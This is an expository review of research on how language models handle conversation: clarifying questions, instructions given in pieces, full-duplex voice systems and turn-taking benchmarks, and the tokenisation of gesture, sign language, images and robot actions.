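Models may fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognise that a question is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions to answer, they typically answered directly more than 95% of the time. Even the Claude models, which asked most often, sought clarification on at most about 5% of ambiguous questions. The models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so their apparent skill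 at spotting ambiguity partly reflects a tendency to call questions ambiguous. The newest model tested was GPT-4.1, so current models may do better.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

A model that rarely asks questions has to work with whatever the user mentions. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how well models do this. One of their examples is a school mathematics problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 every 15 minutes to melting, and wants 60. When the whole problem comes in a single message, the solution is simple. Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs five hours.

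The researchers split the problem into five pieces, and a second model playing the user revealed them one message at a time. If the piece about melting comes last, a model that responds early will give three hours as its answer and then have to change it.

They did the same with 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and summaries, and ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations with 15 models. Performance fell by an average of 39% when the instructions arrived in pieces. The models' best attempts got only 16% worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts at the same instruction more than doubled. In a smaller experiment, two models became less reliable even when the instruction came in two pieces.

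The table shows average scores on four of the tasks for two models, as percentages.

| How the instruction arrived | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per message, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

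Rewording the instruction as separate pieces did little harm (second row). In the last row, the final message contains everything the model needs, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than when it received the same pieces at the start, so the earlier conversation made the task harder. Laban and Hayashi found that the models offered complete solutions too early, filled gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own wrong attempts. Reasoning models did no better, and their longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

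Researchers can run the test on other models with Microsoft's *Lost in Conversation* code. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team found that newer models lost 33% on average, down from 39%, and that some lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming. The loss was also smaller on factual questions that require several steps. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) found an average drop of 17% across ten models answering from memory, and 11.7% when a search system supplied documents based on all the user's messages so far.

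Tests on medical questions found similar problems. On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's average score was 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on the next. The follow-up questions may be harder, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison on identical tasks. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that large models could usually stick to a correct answer under pressure from the user. They were much worse at sticking to a correct decision not to answer. For three models, the rate of declining to answer fell by 29.5 to 50 percentage points.

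### Why models lose track

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the interaction between user and model. The simulated user keeps adding facts but doesn't point out the model's wrong assumptions, so it isn't doing its share of the joint activity. A real user might say "No, I meant the total." Laban, however, suspects that real users cause larger losses because they change their minds partway through. Both could be right, since some users may correct the model and others may change their minds.

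Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem because the record of the conversation lacks information about what the user wants. Their own remedy is evidence against this, at least for this test. A second model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, using guidelines that another model had drawn from earlier failures. GPT-5.2 scored over 90% with complete instructions and 48.5% with instructions in pieces, and the rewriting raised the lower score to 72.6%. The rewriting model had only the conversation and some general guidelines, so the conversation must have contained much of what GPT-5.2 needed. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem either, since a system that stored facts from the conversation and looked them up again raised GPT-4o mini's score by only 2.9 points, while rewriting raised it by 20.3.

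The models' own replies are another possible cause. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, and all of them scored lower when instructions came in pieces, by 13.7 to 22.4 points out of 100. They then replayed the conversations, keeping the user messages but replacing each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", much as a listener might say only "mm-hm" until the speaker has finished.

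On tasks with a right or wrong answer, deleting the model's earlier replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Over all tasks, the average score rose by only 2.7 points. Deletion helped most on tasks that involved writing commands for other software, and it hurt programming, perhaps because earlier drafts contained useful work. A one-way model cannot take back its earlier replies, and these results suggest that deleting all of them is a poor substitute for working out which ones were wrong.

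### Is the format or the training to blame?

Text models may fail to build common ground because a record of turns cannot carry the signals people use, or because training never rewarded their use. The format is a poor explanation for a lack of clarifying questions, since these can be written in any message. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that people on that forum ask for repairs in writing, although they often leave them uncompleted. Models also ask more questions when prompted to.

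A 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues gives direct evidence that training matters. They trained an open model, Mistral 7B, in stages and measured how closely its questions and acknowledgments matched the places where people used them. Training on instructions made no clear difference. Training on preferences made the match worse, and more so the longer it went on. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. They found similar declines in models trained on human preferences with other methods. Developers may have changed their data since then, so the study is better evidence about the cause than about how today's models behave.

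Getting a model to ask questions is easier than getting it to ask them at the right moments. When the researchers instructed GPT-3.5 to ask, its rate of follow-up questions in the emotional support conversations rose from 10.8% to 42.3%, well above the human rate of 27.9%, but the moments it chose matched people's only slightly better than before. Ordinary preference training compares single replies, but a good question helps later in the conversation, so training would have to score several turns together to reward a good question.

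The format may still matter indirectly, by making clarifying questions take more time and effort. Saying "Huh?" takes a fraction of a second, while a typed question makes the user read, type and wait. People who judge one reply at a time may reasonably prefer a decent guess to a question. Liu and colleagues call early guessing a rational strategy for a model trained to be helpful.

The format is the better explanation for the absence of listeners' responses. A wince helps a narrator only if it comes during the story, and a text model receives the story after it has ended. Further training with rewards could teach the model to write a more sympathetic reply, but the reply would still come too late to help the narrator. A transcript could include "mm-hm" as a separate turn, but without timings it would appear to come after the words it accompanied. To respond as the listeners in the storytelling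 experiment did, a system has to receive speech as it happens and be able to act before the speaker stops.

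## Can one token sequence carry two people talking at once?

The first voice assistants built on large language models could not say "mm-hm" while a user was still talking, because they handled complete messages. Newer ones are full-duplex, meaning they listen and speak at the same time, but they still work by predicting what comes next in a sequence.

### Waiting for the user to finish

The original ChatGPT Voice chained three models together, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). One turned the user's speech into text, a language model wrote a reply, and a third model read the reply aloud. Such a chain, called a cascaded system, usually has a delay of several seconds, according to *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024). The transcript also loses the speaker's tone and any background sound. A transcript cut into turns leaves out overlapping speech too, which takes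 up 10% to 20% of speaking time by an estimate cited in *Moshi*.

ChatGPT's later Advanced Voice Mode used one model that took in and produced sound. It answered sooner and could draw on the user's tone. But a small separate program, the turn detector, still used silence to decide when the user had finished. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that a detector cuts the user off if it guesses too early and makes the reply sluggish if it guesses too late.

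If the detector waits for half a second of silence, it will interrupt a user who pauses for 0.7 seconds to remember a name. Every reply will also come at least half a second after the user finishes, more than twice the gap people typically leave. Raising the wait to one second prevents that interruption but doubles the minimum delay. No single setting solves this, because a pause for thought and the end of a turn can be equally silent. People tell them apart by words and intonation, which a silence detector ignores.

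### Moshi's parallel streams

Moshi, which the research lab Kyutai released in 2024, has no turn detector. It continuously takes in the user's voice and produces sound, though its output is mostly silence while the user talks. An earlier research model, dGSLM, also treated two speakers as separate streams, but it did not run in real time and could not draw on a text model's knowledge. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025) describes Moshi as the first open-source system of its kind to hold a spoken dialogue in real time.

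A companion network first turns audio into tokens for Moshi. It cuts the audio into 80-millisecond frames, or 12.5 per second, and describes each frame with eight tokens, each chosen from a list of 2,048. The first token gives a rough version of the sound, and each later one corrects part of the remaining error. Choosing from 2,048 options takes 11 bits, so a frame gets 88 bits and a second of speech gets 1,100. Any detail of the voice that doesn't fit is lost.

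*RetroThinker* (2026) describes how Moshi processes each 80-millisecond step. The main transformer combines the user's audio, Moshi's own audio and Moshi's own text to predict one text token, and a smaller transformer then predicts the eight audio tokens for Moshi's voice. Each prediction can use both voices up to that point but nothing later, so the model is still one-way. Moshi doesn't have to predict the user's audio during a call because the microphone supplies it, just as a chatbot doesn't have to predict the user's typed messages. But Moshi receives new user audio every 80 milliseconds, while a chatbot receives the user's text once per message.

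The text stream holds the words Moshi is about to pronounce. Défossez and colleagues found that writing them slightly ahead of the sound greatly improved the speech. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) notes that most of this stream is padding. Someone who says three short words a second would fill about three of the stream's 12.5 positions per second.

Moshi replies in about 200 milliseconds, as fast as people do, but it often speaks too soon. On Full-Duplex-Bench, a widely used test of conversational timing, it took the turn in about 98% of the cases where a user had only paused. It also did worse than slower systems on general knowledge, scoring 16.7% on TriviaQA, while GLM-4-Voice, which waits for its turn, scored 47.5%.

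Even so, Moshi's internal activity contains information about what its partner will do next. In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,880 conversations between two copies of Moshi, about 80 hours in total. Small networks trained on one copy's activity predicted better than chance when the other copy was about to stop, and whether it would then continue or give up the turn. Noise on the line weakened the predictions. All the conversations began from the same prompt about a medical appointment, so some of the accuracy may come from their similar rhythm.

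### Slices of 200 milliseconds

In May 2026, the company Thinking Machines applied the same principle to a much larger model, with 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. This model also takes in video. The company's *Interaction Models* describes how the model divides time into 200-millisecond slices, repeatedly reading one slice of input and then producing one slice of output. People perceive the two streams as simultaneous, but "the model receives a single interleaved token sequence".

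Suppose a user is describing a near accident. Here are six slices, with words standing in for the sounds.

| Slice | The model reads | The model then produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "brakes" | silence |
| 2 | "failed" | silence |
| 3 | a short pause | "mm-" |
| 4 | "so I" | "hm" |
| 5 | "steered" | silence |
| 6 | "left" | silence |

Reading the table row by row gives the model's sequence: "brakes", silence, "failed", silence, pause, "mm-", "so I", "hm" and so on. *Native Interaction Models* (2026) writes the order as input 0, output 0, input 1, output 1. The model produces "mm-" after it has read the pause, so the user hears it at about the time they say "so I". The two voices overlap in the room, but their tokens alternate in the sequence. A detector that treated 200 milliseconds of silence as the end of a turn would have started a full reply at slice 3.

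In a blog post, Sean Goedecke objects that the model doesn't literally listen and speak at once, because at any moment it is either reading tokens or writing them. He adds that Moshi and others had already used the idea. Both points are correct, but "full-duplex" describes how the system behaves towards the user, who can't hear the alternation if the slices are short enough.

The slices also let the model keep time. If a user asks for a reminder to breathe every four seconds, the model has to speak once every 20 slices. A text model would need timestamps for this. Thinking Machines built its own tests of abilities like this, such as speaking at set times or counting push-ups in a video, and reports that existing commercial systems stayed silent or answered wrongly.

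Thinking Machines also compared its model with turn-based rivals on existing tests. The delay is the time before the model replies to a finished turn. The overlap score covers four situations: the user interrupts, the user says something like "mm-hm", the user talks to somebody else, or other people talk in the background. The last column shows scores on a test of intelligence and following spoken instructions.

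| System | Delay (seconds) | Overlap score | Spoken instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' model | 0.40 | 77.8 | 43.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 0.57 | 54.3 | 26.8 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 | 48.3 | 34.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 0.94 | 45.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 1.18 | 46.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning | 1.63 | 47.8 | 48.5 |
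| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 2.14 | 39.0 | not reported |

The lead over the next system in handling overlap is more than 23 points. Only GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting did better on spoken instructions, and it took four times as long to reply. However, the overlap test plays fixed recordings, so the "user" never reacts to what the model does.

Shorter slices let a model reply sooner but make it more likely to speak during a user's pause. *D2* (2026) converted turn-based speech models to full-duplex ones and tried slices from 80 to 1,040 milliseconds. With the shortest slices, a converted Qwen3-Omni replied after 0.52 seconds but stayed silent through only 21% of users' pauses. With the longest, it stayed silent through 62% but took 1.38 seconds to reply. A model that decides less often has heard more by the time it decides, so this is a milder form of the trade-off that turn detectors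 face.

### GPT-Live and the second model

OpenAI brought full-duplex speech to ChatGPT in July 2026 with GPT-Live. Many times a second, the model chooses whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. In September, when the model opened to other developers, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) reported a gain of 30 percentage points on Full-Duplex-Bench over GPT-Realtime-2.1, a turn-based model. Thinking Machines had a lead of about the same size over the previous version, so two companies have found a similar benefit from no longer dividing conversation into turns.

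When a question needs a web search or long reasoning, GPT-Live passes the work to a second model and keeps talking to the user until the result arrives. The second model was GPT-5.5 at launch, and developers can now choose GPT-6 Astra or another company's model. Uberti and Malkani explain that the software loads the conversation so far into the second model at the start of a call, so that it can begin work as soon as GPT-Live needs it. The audio travels on a separate path, so a slow search doesn't interrupt the voice.

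Dropping turns caused problems elsewhere in the product. GPT-Live produces two overlapping streams of sound, but ChatGPT displays a conversation as messages, and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems also require messages. A server therefore has to work out the turns afterwards, using partial transcripts and timing to infer who has the floor. The newest message stays provisional because its text, timing and even its speaker may change as more speech arrives. The server makes the message final once one speaker has held the floor for long enough.

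In the story about the brakes, the server should show one message from the user and leave out the model's "mm-hm". If the model had broken in with "Wait, was anyone hurt?", that should probably be its own message. Finalizing a message too early fragments the history, and waiting too long delays everything that depends on the message. OpenAI keeps a quick version for the screen and a final one for its records. These records resemble a text chatbot's input, except that software writes them for other software and the voice model doesn't depend on them.

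### Pauses and turns as tokens

Moshi needed 7 million hours of audio for its pretraining. Chen, He and colleagues showed in *An LLM Is All You Need* (November 2026) that an existing model can acquire full-duplex behaviour with much less training. They started with Qwen3-Omni, which already understood speech but took turns. They froze its 30 billion parameters and trained about 97 million new ones in roughly 30 hours on a single processor.

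Their model writes one token for every 80-millisecond frame. The token can be a piece of a word, but 17 new ones deal only with timing. One means that nothing new happens in the frame, others mark pauses of different lengths, and two more mark the start and end of the model's turn to speak. The model learns when to speak the same way it learns what to say, by predicting the next token. A second network turns the tokens into a voice, reading each word about a quarter of a second before it has to pronounce it.

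Drawing a token at random 12.5 times a second is risky, because one stray word during the user's turn gives the model a history unlike anything in its training. Chen and colleagues therefore let the model only stay silent or start speaking when it is silent, and only continue, pause or give up its turn when it is speaking. The software blocks every other token the same way the causal mask blocks later words.

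To teach the model to stop talking when interrupted, they moved some of the user's questions earlier in ordinary dialogues, so that each overlapped the model's answer for about a second, and then cut the answer short. They had only 701 dialogues for teaching backchannels, the short signals such as "mm-hm" that listeners give, and repeated each one eight times.

The resulting model wrongly took the turn in 17% of artificial pauses and 27% of recorded ones, compared with 58% and 48% for the best of the other open systems. It gave a backchannel about every 14 seconds, while PersonaPlex, a descendant of Moshi, gave one every 40. But it replied more slowly than PersonaPlex, and its answers after an interruption were less relevant. On InteractionBench, a test the same researchers designed, it completed 26% of spoken tasks, the best of the open systems, while GPT-Realtime completed 70%.

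Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, also separate when to speak from what to say. When they first trained a model to imitate recorded human conversations, its average error in when it started speaking on telephone calls rose from 0.98 to 1.14 seconds. They then rewarded the model for good timing only in short windows around events such as an interruption, and the error fell to 0.69 seconds. Its scores on knowledge and reasoning rose slightly. Full-duplex models have usually scored lower on such tests than turn-based ones, and this result suggests that the weakness comes from how developers train them and is not an unavoidable result of good timing.

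### What counts as good timing

These scores depend on what a test treats as correct, and recordings of people show that some common rules are wrong. Under many tests, a system should stop promptly when a listener cuts in. *Continue, Adapt, or Yield* (Lu, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) found that human speakers gave way in 39% of 61 attempts to take the floor. In 46%, they kept talking but acknowledged or worked in what the other person had said.

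Lu and colleagues then played the same recordings to PersonaPlex, which spoke in the original speaker's place. Some listeners had tried to help, for example by supplying a name the speaker couldn't remember. The human speakers used or acknowledged this help 68% of the time, while PersonaPlex did so 35% of the time. The study tested one fairly small model. Another AI model labelled the responses, and it agreed with a human reviewer on 76% of those that could be compared.

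*Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) introduces a test that compares a system's timing with that of people in the same situation. Annotators judged the speaker's intention, such as wanting an immediate answer, asking a rhetorical question, holding the floor to think, or inviting a backchannel like "mm-hm". The best of eleven systems scored 0.47, while people scored 0.86.

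People replied within a second to 78% of the speakers who wanted an immediate answer, but to only 7% of those asking rhetorical questions. Moshi replied that fast at least 95% of the time in both cases. When a speaker invited a backchannel, 63% of the time people began it before the speaker had finished. PersonaPlex did so 14% of the time, and every other system less than 6%. The systems' backchannels were also longer, with a median of 8.4 seconds compared with 1.1 for people.

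The two highest scores went to GPT-Realtime-2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which rely on turn detection, while Moshi, a full-duplex model, came tenth of eleven. A full-duplex design makes good timing possible, but the model still has to learn it. The test did not include GPT-Live or Thinking Machines' model, so it provides little evidence about the strongest full-duplex systems. *DuplexAct-Bench* (Xing, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems in English and Chinese and found similarly uneven results, with the quality of what a system said often not matching the quality of its timing.

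Backchannels alone may be an easier problem. In *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-Duplex Models*, Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026) added a small component to PersonaPlex that estimates at every step whether a backchannel should begin, with an adjustable threshold. Raters scored its backchannels 4.37 out of 5 for appropriateness, compared with 4.34 for the original human ones. Backchannels at random moments still got 3.77, so the raters were fairly forgiving. But with the threshold matched to the human rate, the model wrongly took the turn in 58% of artificial pauses, up from 48%.

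Most of these tests use recordings, which can't respond to the system. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) lets full-duplex models talk to each other and finds that a model's performance depends on its partner and on the task, as Herbert Clark's account of conversation as a joint activity would predict. A single score therefore can't describe how well a model converses.

### What a clock changes

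A model does not need to process conversation in turns. Moshi, Thinking Machines' model, GPT-Live and the model by Chen and colleagues all work without them. Turns remain a convenience for the software around these models, and OpenAI still offers turn detection to developers who want it.

The one-way sequence is harder to give up in live conversation than in writing. A diffusion model can fill in the end of a page before the beginning, but no model can read what a user has not yet said. A conversational model can only vary the order in which it generates its own next stretch of speech. *DiffuPlex* (2026) does this, using a rolling form of masked diffusion to speed up a full-duplex model.

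When a sequence is tied to clock time, silence takes up as much of it as speech. Moshi's context of 3,000 steps lasts four minutes, however little anyone says. Thinking Machines lists long sessions among its model's limitations. OpenAI handles the problem by shortening the record during the call. A second copy of the model loads the shortened version while the first keeps talking, and the software then switches to the second copy.

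Having to produce audio in real time also limits how much a model can think before it speaks. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering, but a model that must produce a slice of sound every 200 milliseconds cannot. Thinking Machines uses a background model for the same reason as OpenAI. On a test of spoken reasoning, its model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model. Delegation can also go wrong. In *Context Spanning* (2026), an independent attempt to link a full-duplex model to an outside language model, the system produced backchannels more often than earlier systems, but the benchmark counted more of them as taking the turn. The system also did poorly in conversations where one turn built on another.

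Current voice products therefore support only part of the claim that one model can handle every kind of language. The fast model and the slow one both extend a sequence from left to right, so one method covers both jobs. But they have separate parameters, and the fast model decides when to say "mm-hm" while the slow one works out the hard answers.

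## Can gesture, sign and images be put into the same sequence?

A voice model that receives only sound misses the speaker's hands and face, which carry part of the message in spoken conversation and much of the grammar in a sign language. Engineers can also turn pictures and movements into tokens, and some models place these in the same sequence as words.

### Hands and faces in ordinary talk

McNeill (2002), in *Gesture and Language Dialectic*, describes a speaker retelling a cartoon in which a character climbs up the inside of a drainpipe. She said "he goes up through it this time" and raised her open right hand, palm up and fingers spread like a basket. The hand stood for the character, its movement for the climb and its hollow shape for the inside of the pipe. The words "up" and "through" express the climb and the inside one after the other, but the gesture shows both at once, together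 with the character.

Gestures like this have no fixed vocabulary. McNeill points out that the hand stood for the character only because of what the whole gesture meant, and that in another gesture it could have stood for something else. Words are easier to list in advance because their meanings are more stable.

The drainpipe gesture adds little, since a listener who only heard the sentence would still know that the character went up through something. But when someone says "the fish was this big", they show the size with their hands, and a transcript leaves the size out. McNeill argues in *Hand and Mind* (1995) that gestures convey ideas that language cannot always express.

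In *Multimodal Language Processing in Human Communication*, Holler and Levinson (2019) also note that many hand gestures add information to speech, but they focus mainly on timing. Lip movements tend to start 100 to 300 milliseconds before the sound they produce, and a gesture can start several hundred milliseconds to several seconds before the related words. Listeners have to match each signal to the right words and ignore movements that mean nothing, such as scratching an arm.

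Holler and Levinson report that people answer a question faster when a hand or head gesture comes with it. In *The multimodal facilitation effect in human communication* (Drijvers and Holler, 2022), participants repeated recorded conversation aloud as they heard it. They were faster when they could see the speaker, and the more they could see, the fewer mistakes they made. Visible signals therefore help people process speech even when the words alone would be enough.

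### Grammar in several places at once

Sign languages use the face and body for grammar, so signers cannot leave them out as hearing people can leave out gestures on the telephone. *Including Signed Languages in Natural Language Processing* (Yin, Moryossef and colleagues, 2021) gives figures of around 200 sign languages and up to 70 million deaf people. It cites a 1972 finding that a sign in American Sign Language (ASL) takes about twice as long to produce as an English word, although the two languages convey information at similar rates. Signers make up some of the difference by expressing several things at once. To say "that cup", a signer can sign "cup" with one hand while pointing at the cup with the other.

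Signers can also assign a place in the space around them to someone who is absent, then point to it later to refer to that person. Some verbs move from the subject's place to the object's. If Ana's place is on the left and Ben's is on the right, moving the sign for "give" from left to right means Ana gives something to Ben, and moving it from right to left means Ben gives something to Ana.

Many signs are not in any dictionary. *Machine Translation for Sign Languages* (Mercanoglu Sincan, Pelykh and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that fixed vocabulary may account for less than 60% of signing. To describe a car parking, for example, a signer can let a flat hand stand for the car and move it along the car's path. Signers can also slow a verb's movement to mean "slowly", where English would add a word.

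### What a gloss leaves out

No signing community has widely adopted a written form of its language. Researchers often transcribe signing as glosses, which give each sign a label, usually a word from a spoken language in capital letters. An ordinary language model can process the resulting string.

Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs*, give an example of what such a string can lose. In ASL, "You are ready" and "Are you ready?" differ only in the eyebrows. A simple gloss of the hand signs would look something like this:

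| | "You are ready." | "Are you ready?" |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | YOU, then READY | YOU, then READY |
| Eyebrows | not raised | raised |
| Gloss | YOU READY | YOU READY |

A translation system that receives only the gloss has to guess whether the sentence is a question. In the example of Ana and Ben, a gloss with only GIVE would omit who gave and who received. Yin and colleagues conclude that single-line glosses inevitably lose information, including some of the meaning.

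An extra token for raised eyebrows would repair the gloss in the table, but it would have to specify which signs the eyebrows accompany. Other sentences would need tokens for the head, the gaze, the place of each sign and the path of each movement. A sequence can hold all of this if someone writes it down, but Yin and colleagues report that annotating one minute of signing can take up to 600 minutes.

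Another drawback of glosses is that signers do not generally read or write them, so a system that translates English into glosses is of little direct use to signers (*Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses*, 2022). Of the 14 gloss translation studies that the paper reviewed, 8 did not adequately discuss the limitations of glosses.

Good results with glosses can also depend on an easy subject. Yin and colleagues trained the same kind of model to translate glosses of German Sign Language into German. It scored 22.17 BLEU on television weather forecasts, but only 3.2 on a collection of natural signing by 330 native signers on a wide range of subjects.

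### Models that watch the signing

Researchers increasingly train models to translate video directly into text, without glosses. A common test is How2Sign, about 80 hours of ASL recorded in a studio. The table shows scores on BLEU-4, a version of BLEU that counts matching runs of up to four words. The first three come from *Attention-Steered Vision-Language Models for Sign Language Translation* (2026) and the last from *VTaMo* (2026).

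| Model | Trained to translate signing | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | no | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 1.41 |
| Uni-Sign | yes | 14.90 |
| VTaMo | yes | 18.47 |

In 2025, a leading general model could hardly translate any signing, and specialised models did much better but still translated poorly. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues warn that BLEU penalises valid paraphrases, so the scores probably understate how well the best systems translate.

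General models do better on single signs. *CNSL-bench* (Zhao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on signs from the official dictionary of Chinese national sign language, with four possible meanings to choose from for each sign. GPT-5, the best of them, was right 57% of the time from video and 90% from a written description of the movement. People were right about 97% of the time in both cases. The descriptions may make the test easier, since the entry for carbon dioxide, for example, mentions its chemical formula. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

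Karabüklü and colleagues investigated which signals SHuBERT, a leading open model of ASL, uses. They tested it joined to a text model that writes English one byte at a time. SHuBERT receives separate images of the face and each hand, as well as the position of the body. For each of 1,275 videos, the researchers checked whether the system gave a correct translation a higher probability than a wrong one that differed in a single respect. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

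The system preferred the right number 87% of the time and the right fingerspelled word, such as a name, 78% of the time. When the researchers covered the hands, these scores fell to 61% and 49%. When choosing between a statement and a question, the system almost always preferred the statement. It was right for 97% of statements but only 9% of the 93 questions that were marked by the eyebrows alone. Covering the eyes and eyebrows did not change its score on those questions.

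The input included the eyebrows, so the failure was in what the system had learned. Karabüklü and colleagues did not establish why, but one cause may have been that statements were much more common than questions in the training data. If they were ten times as common, raised eyebrows would have to be more than ten times as likely in a question as in a statement for "Are you ready?" to be the better guess. A network that detects eyebrows only roughly would choose the statement nearly every time.

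More data would probably help. The largest collection that Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues list, YouTube-SL-25, has 3,207 hours of video in 25 sign languages. Moshi, the full-duplex voice model, was pretrained on about 2,000 times as many hours of audio.

### Turning pictures into tokens

SHuBERT's text model writes tokens but takes in the signing in another form. To write pictures as well as words, a language model can use a vocabulary of image tokens. *Emu3* (2024) describes a model that does this for images of 512 by 512 pixels, in three steps:

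1. A network compresses the image into a grid of 64 by 64 cells, so that each cell corresponds to a patch of 8 by 8 pixels.
2. The software replaces the description of each cell with the closest match from a codebook, a learned list of 32,768 patterns. The number of the matching pattern is the token.
3. The software writes out the tokens line by line and adds a special token at each line break.

The result is a string of 4,096 image tokens. A second network can turn them back into a picture, though some detail is lost. Each token is one of 32,768 patterns, which takes 15 bits to record, so the whole image takes about 7.7 kilobytes, roughly a hundredth of the 786 kilobytes in the original pixels. For video, the same number of tokens covers four frames, and another special token marks the frame breaks.

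Movement can be turned into tokens in a similar way. Some systems that produce signing from text first learn a codebook of short motions. According to Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues, each token in the early versions described the whole body, and the codebook often captured large torso movements at the expense of the hands and face. A codebook can therefore reproduce most of a movement accurately and still lose the part that carries the meaning. Later systems process the hands and body in separate streams, which improved how well the hands were reproduced.

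### Emu3 and next-token prediction

*Emu3*, subtitled "Next-Token Prediction is All You Need", describes an 8-billion-parameter model with the same basic design as a language model, trained on text, images and video. To keep image tokens from dominating training, its developers halved their weight in the loss. Some of the data put the caption before the image, which taught the model to generate images from descriptions, and the rest put the caption after, which taught it to describe images.

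The table compares Emu3 with other models on GenEval, a test of whether an image contains what the prompt asked for. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | How it makes images | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | diffusion | 0.74 |
| DALL-E 3 | diffusion | 0.67 |
| Emu3 | next-token prediction | 0.66 |
| Transfusion | diffusion, with next-token prediction for text | 0.63 |
| SDXL | diffusion | 0.55 |
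| Show-o | diffusion, with next-token prediction for text | 0.53 |
| Chameleon | next-token prediction | 0.39 |

Emu3 and DALL-E 3 were scored on short prompts that another model had first expanded, so the comparison slightly favours them. People who judged images for 100 prompts also rated Emu3 above SDXL and about level with DALL-E 3. However, Transfusion did better than Emu3 on a measure of how closely a model's images resemble real ones overall (6.78 against 12.8, where lower is better).

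These results were good evidence in 2024 that next-token prediction could work for pictures, which earlier attempts such as Chameleon had left in doubt. But Emu3's subtitle overstates them, because Emu3 could not have drawn anything without the network that turns images into tokens, and that network learned by reproducing pictures rather than by predicting the next token.

### Diffusion for pictures, one-way prediction for text

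*Emu3.5* (2025) describes a successor to Emu3 that is still trained by next-token prediction but no longer generates images that way. The model has 34 billion parameters and was pretrained on 13 trillion tokens, mostly from internet videos. It needs about 4,000 tokens for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and generating them one at a time is slow.

The developers therefore trained the finished model further so that it draws by block diffusion, treating each picture as one block, but still writes text one token at a time. They report that the change made drawing about 20 times faster with no loss of quality, and that the model was comparable to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

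Other designs combine the two methods from the start. Transfusion, which Meta researchers introduced in 2024, trains one transformer to predict the next text token and remove noise from images. It keeps image patches as continuous numbers, so it needs no codebook. Show-o uses image tokens but fills them in by masked diffusion.

Both kinds of design keep text and images in one sequence and one set of parameters but drop the one-way order inside each picture. The table does not show that this makes better pictures, since Emu3 scored higher than both mixed models on GenEval. The strongest reason to use a mixed design is speed, as it was with diffusion for text.

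### Actions as tokens

Gato, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, went further than these image models by including actions in the sequence. DeepMind turned button presses and robot-arm movements into tokens, put them in a sequence with the model's visual input, and trained it to predict the actions that experts had taken. With one set of parameters, Gato could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm.

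Later robot models used the same method. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) writes each movement as a few whole numbers from 0 to 255. If a gripper can move up to 10 centimetres to either side in one step, each number covers about 0.8 millimetres. That is precise enough to pick up a cup, but perhaps not to thread a needle.

For robot tasks, Emu3.5 instead generates a written description of the next stage and an image of how the scene should look. Another system produces the motor commands.

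### What the serialisation argument proves

Defenders of the one-way design can argue that it must be possible to put gesture, sign and images into the same sequence. A computer stores every file as a string of zeros and ones, so a film of two people signing is already a sequence. By the chain rule of probability, next-token probabilities can describe any collection of such films exactly.

Recordings of language, including gesture and sign, can be written as strings, but so can X-rays, birdsong and tax records. If "language can be modelled as a one-way sequence of tokens" means only this, the claim is nearly empty, because no recording could prove it wrong. The model is then adequate only in the sense that it can represent the data. Signers' use of several channels at once does not refute this claim either, since a file can list simultaneous events one after another and give the time of each.

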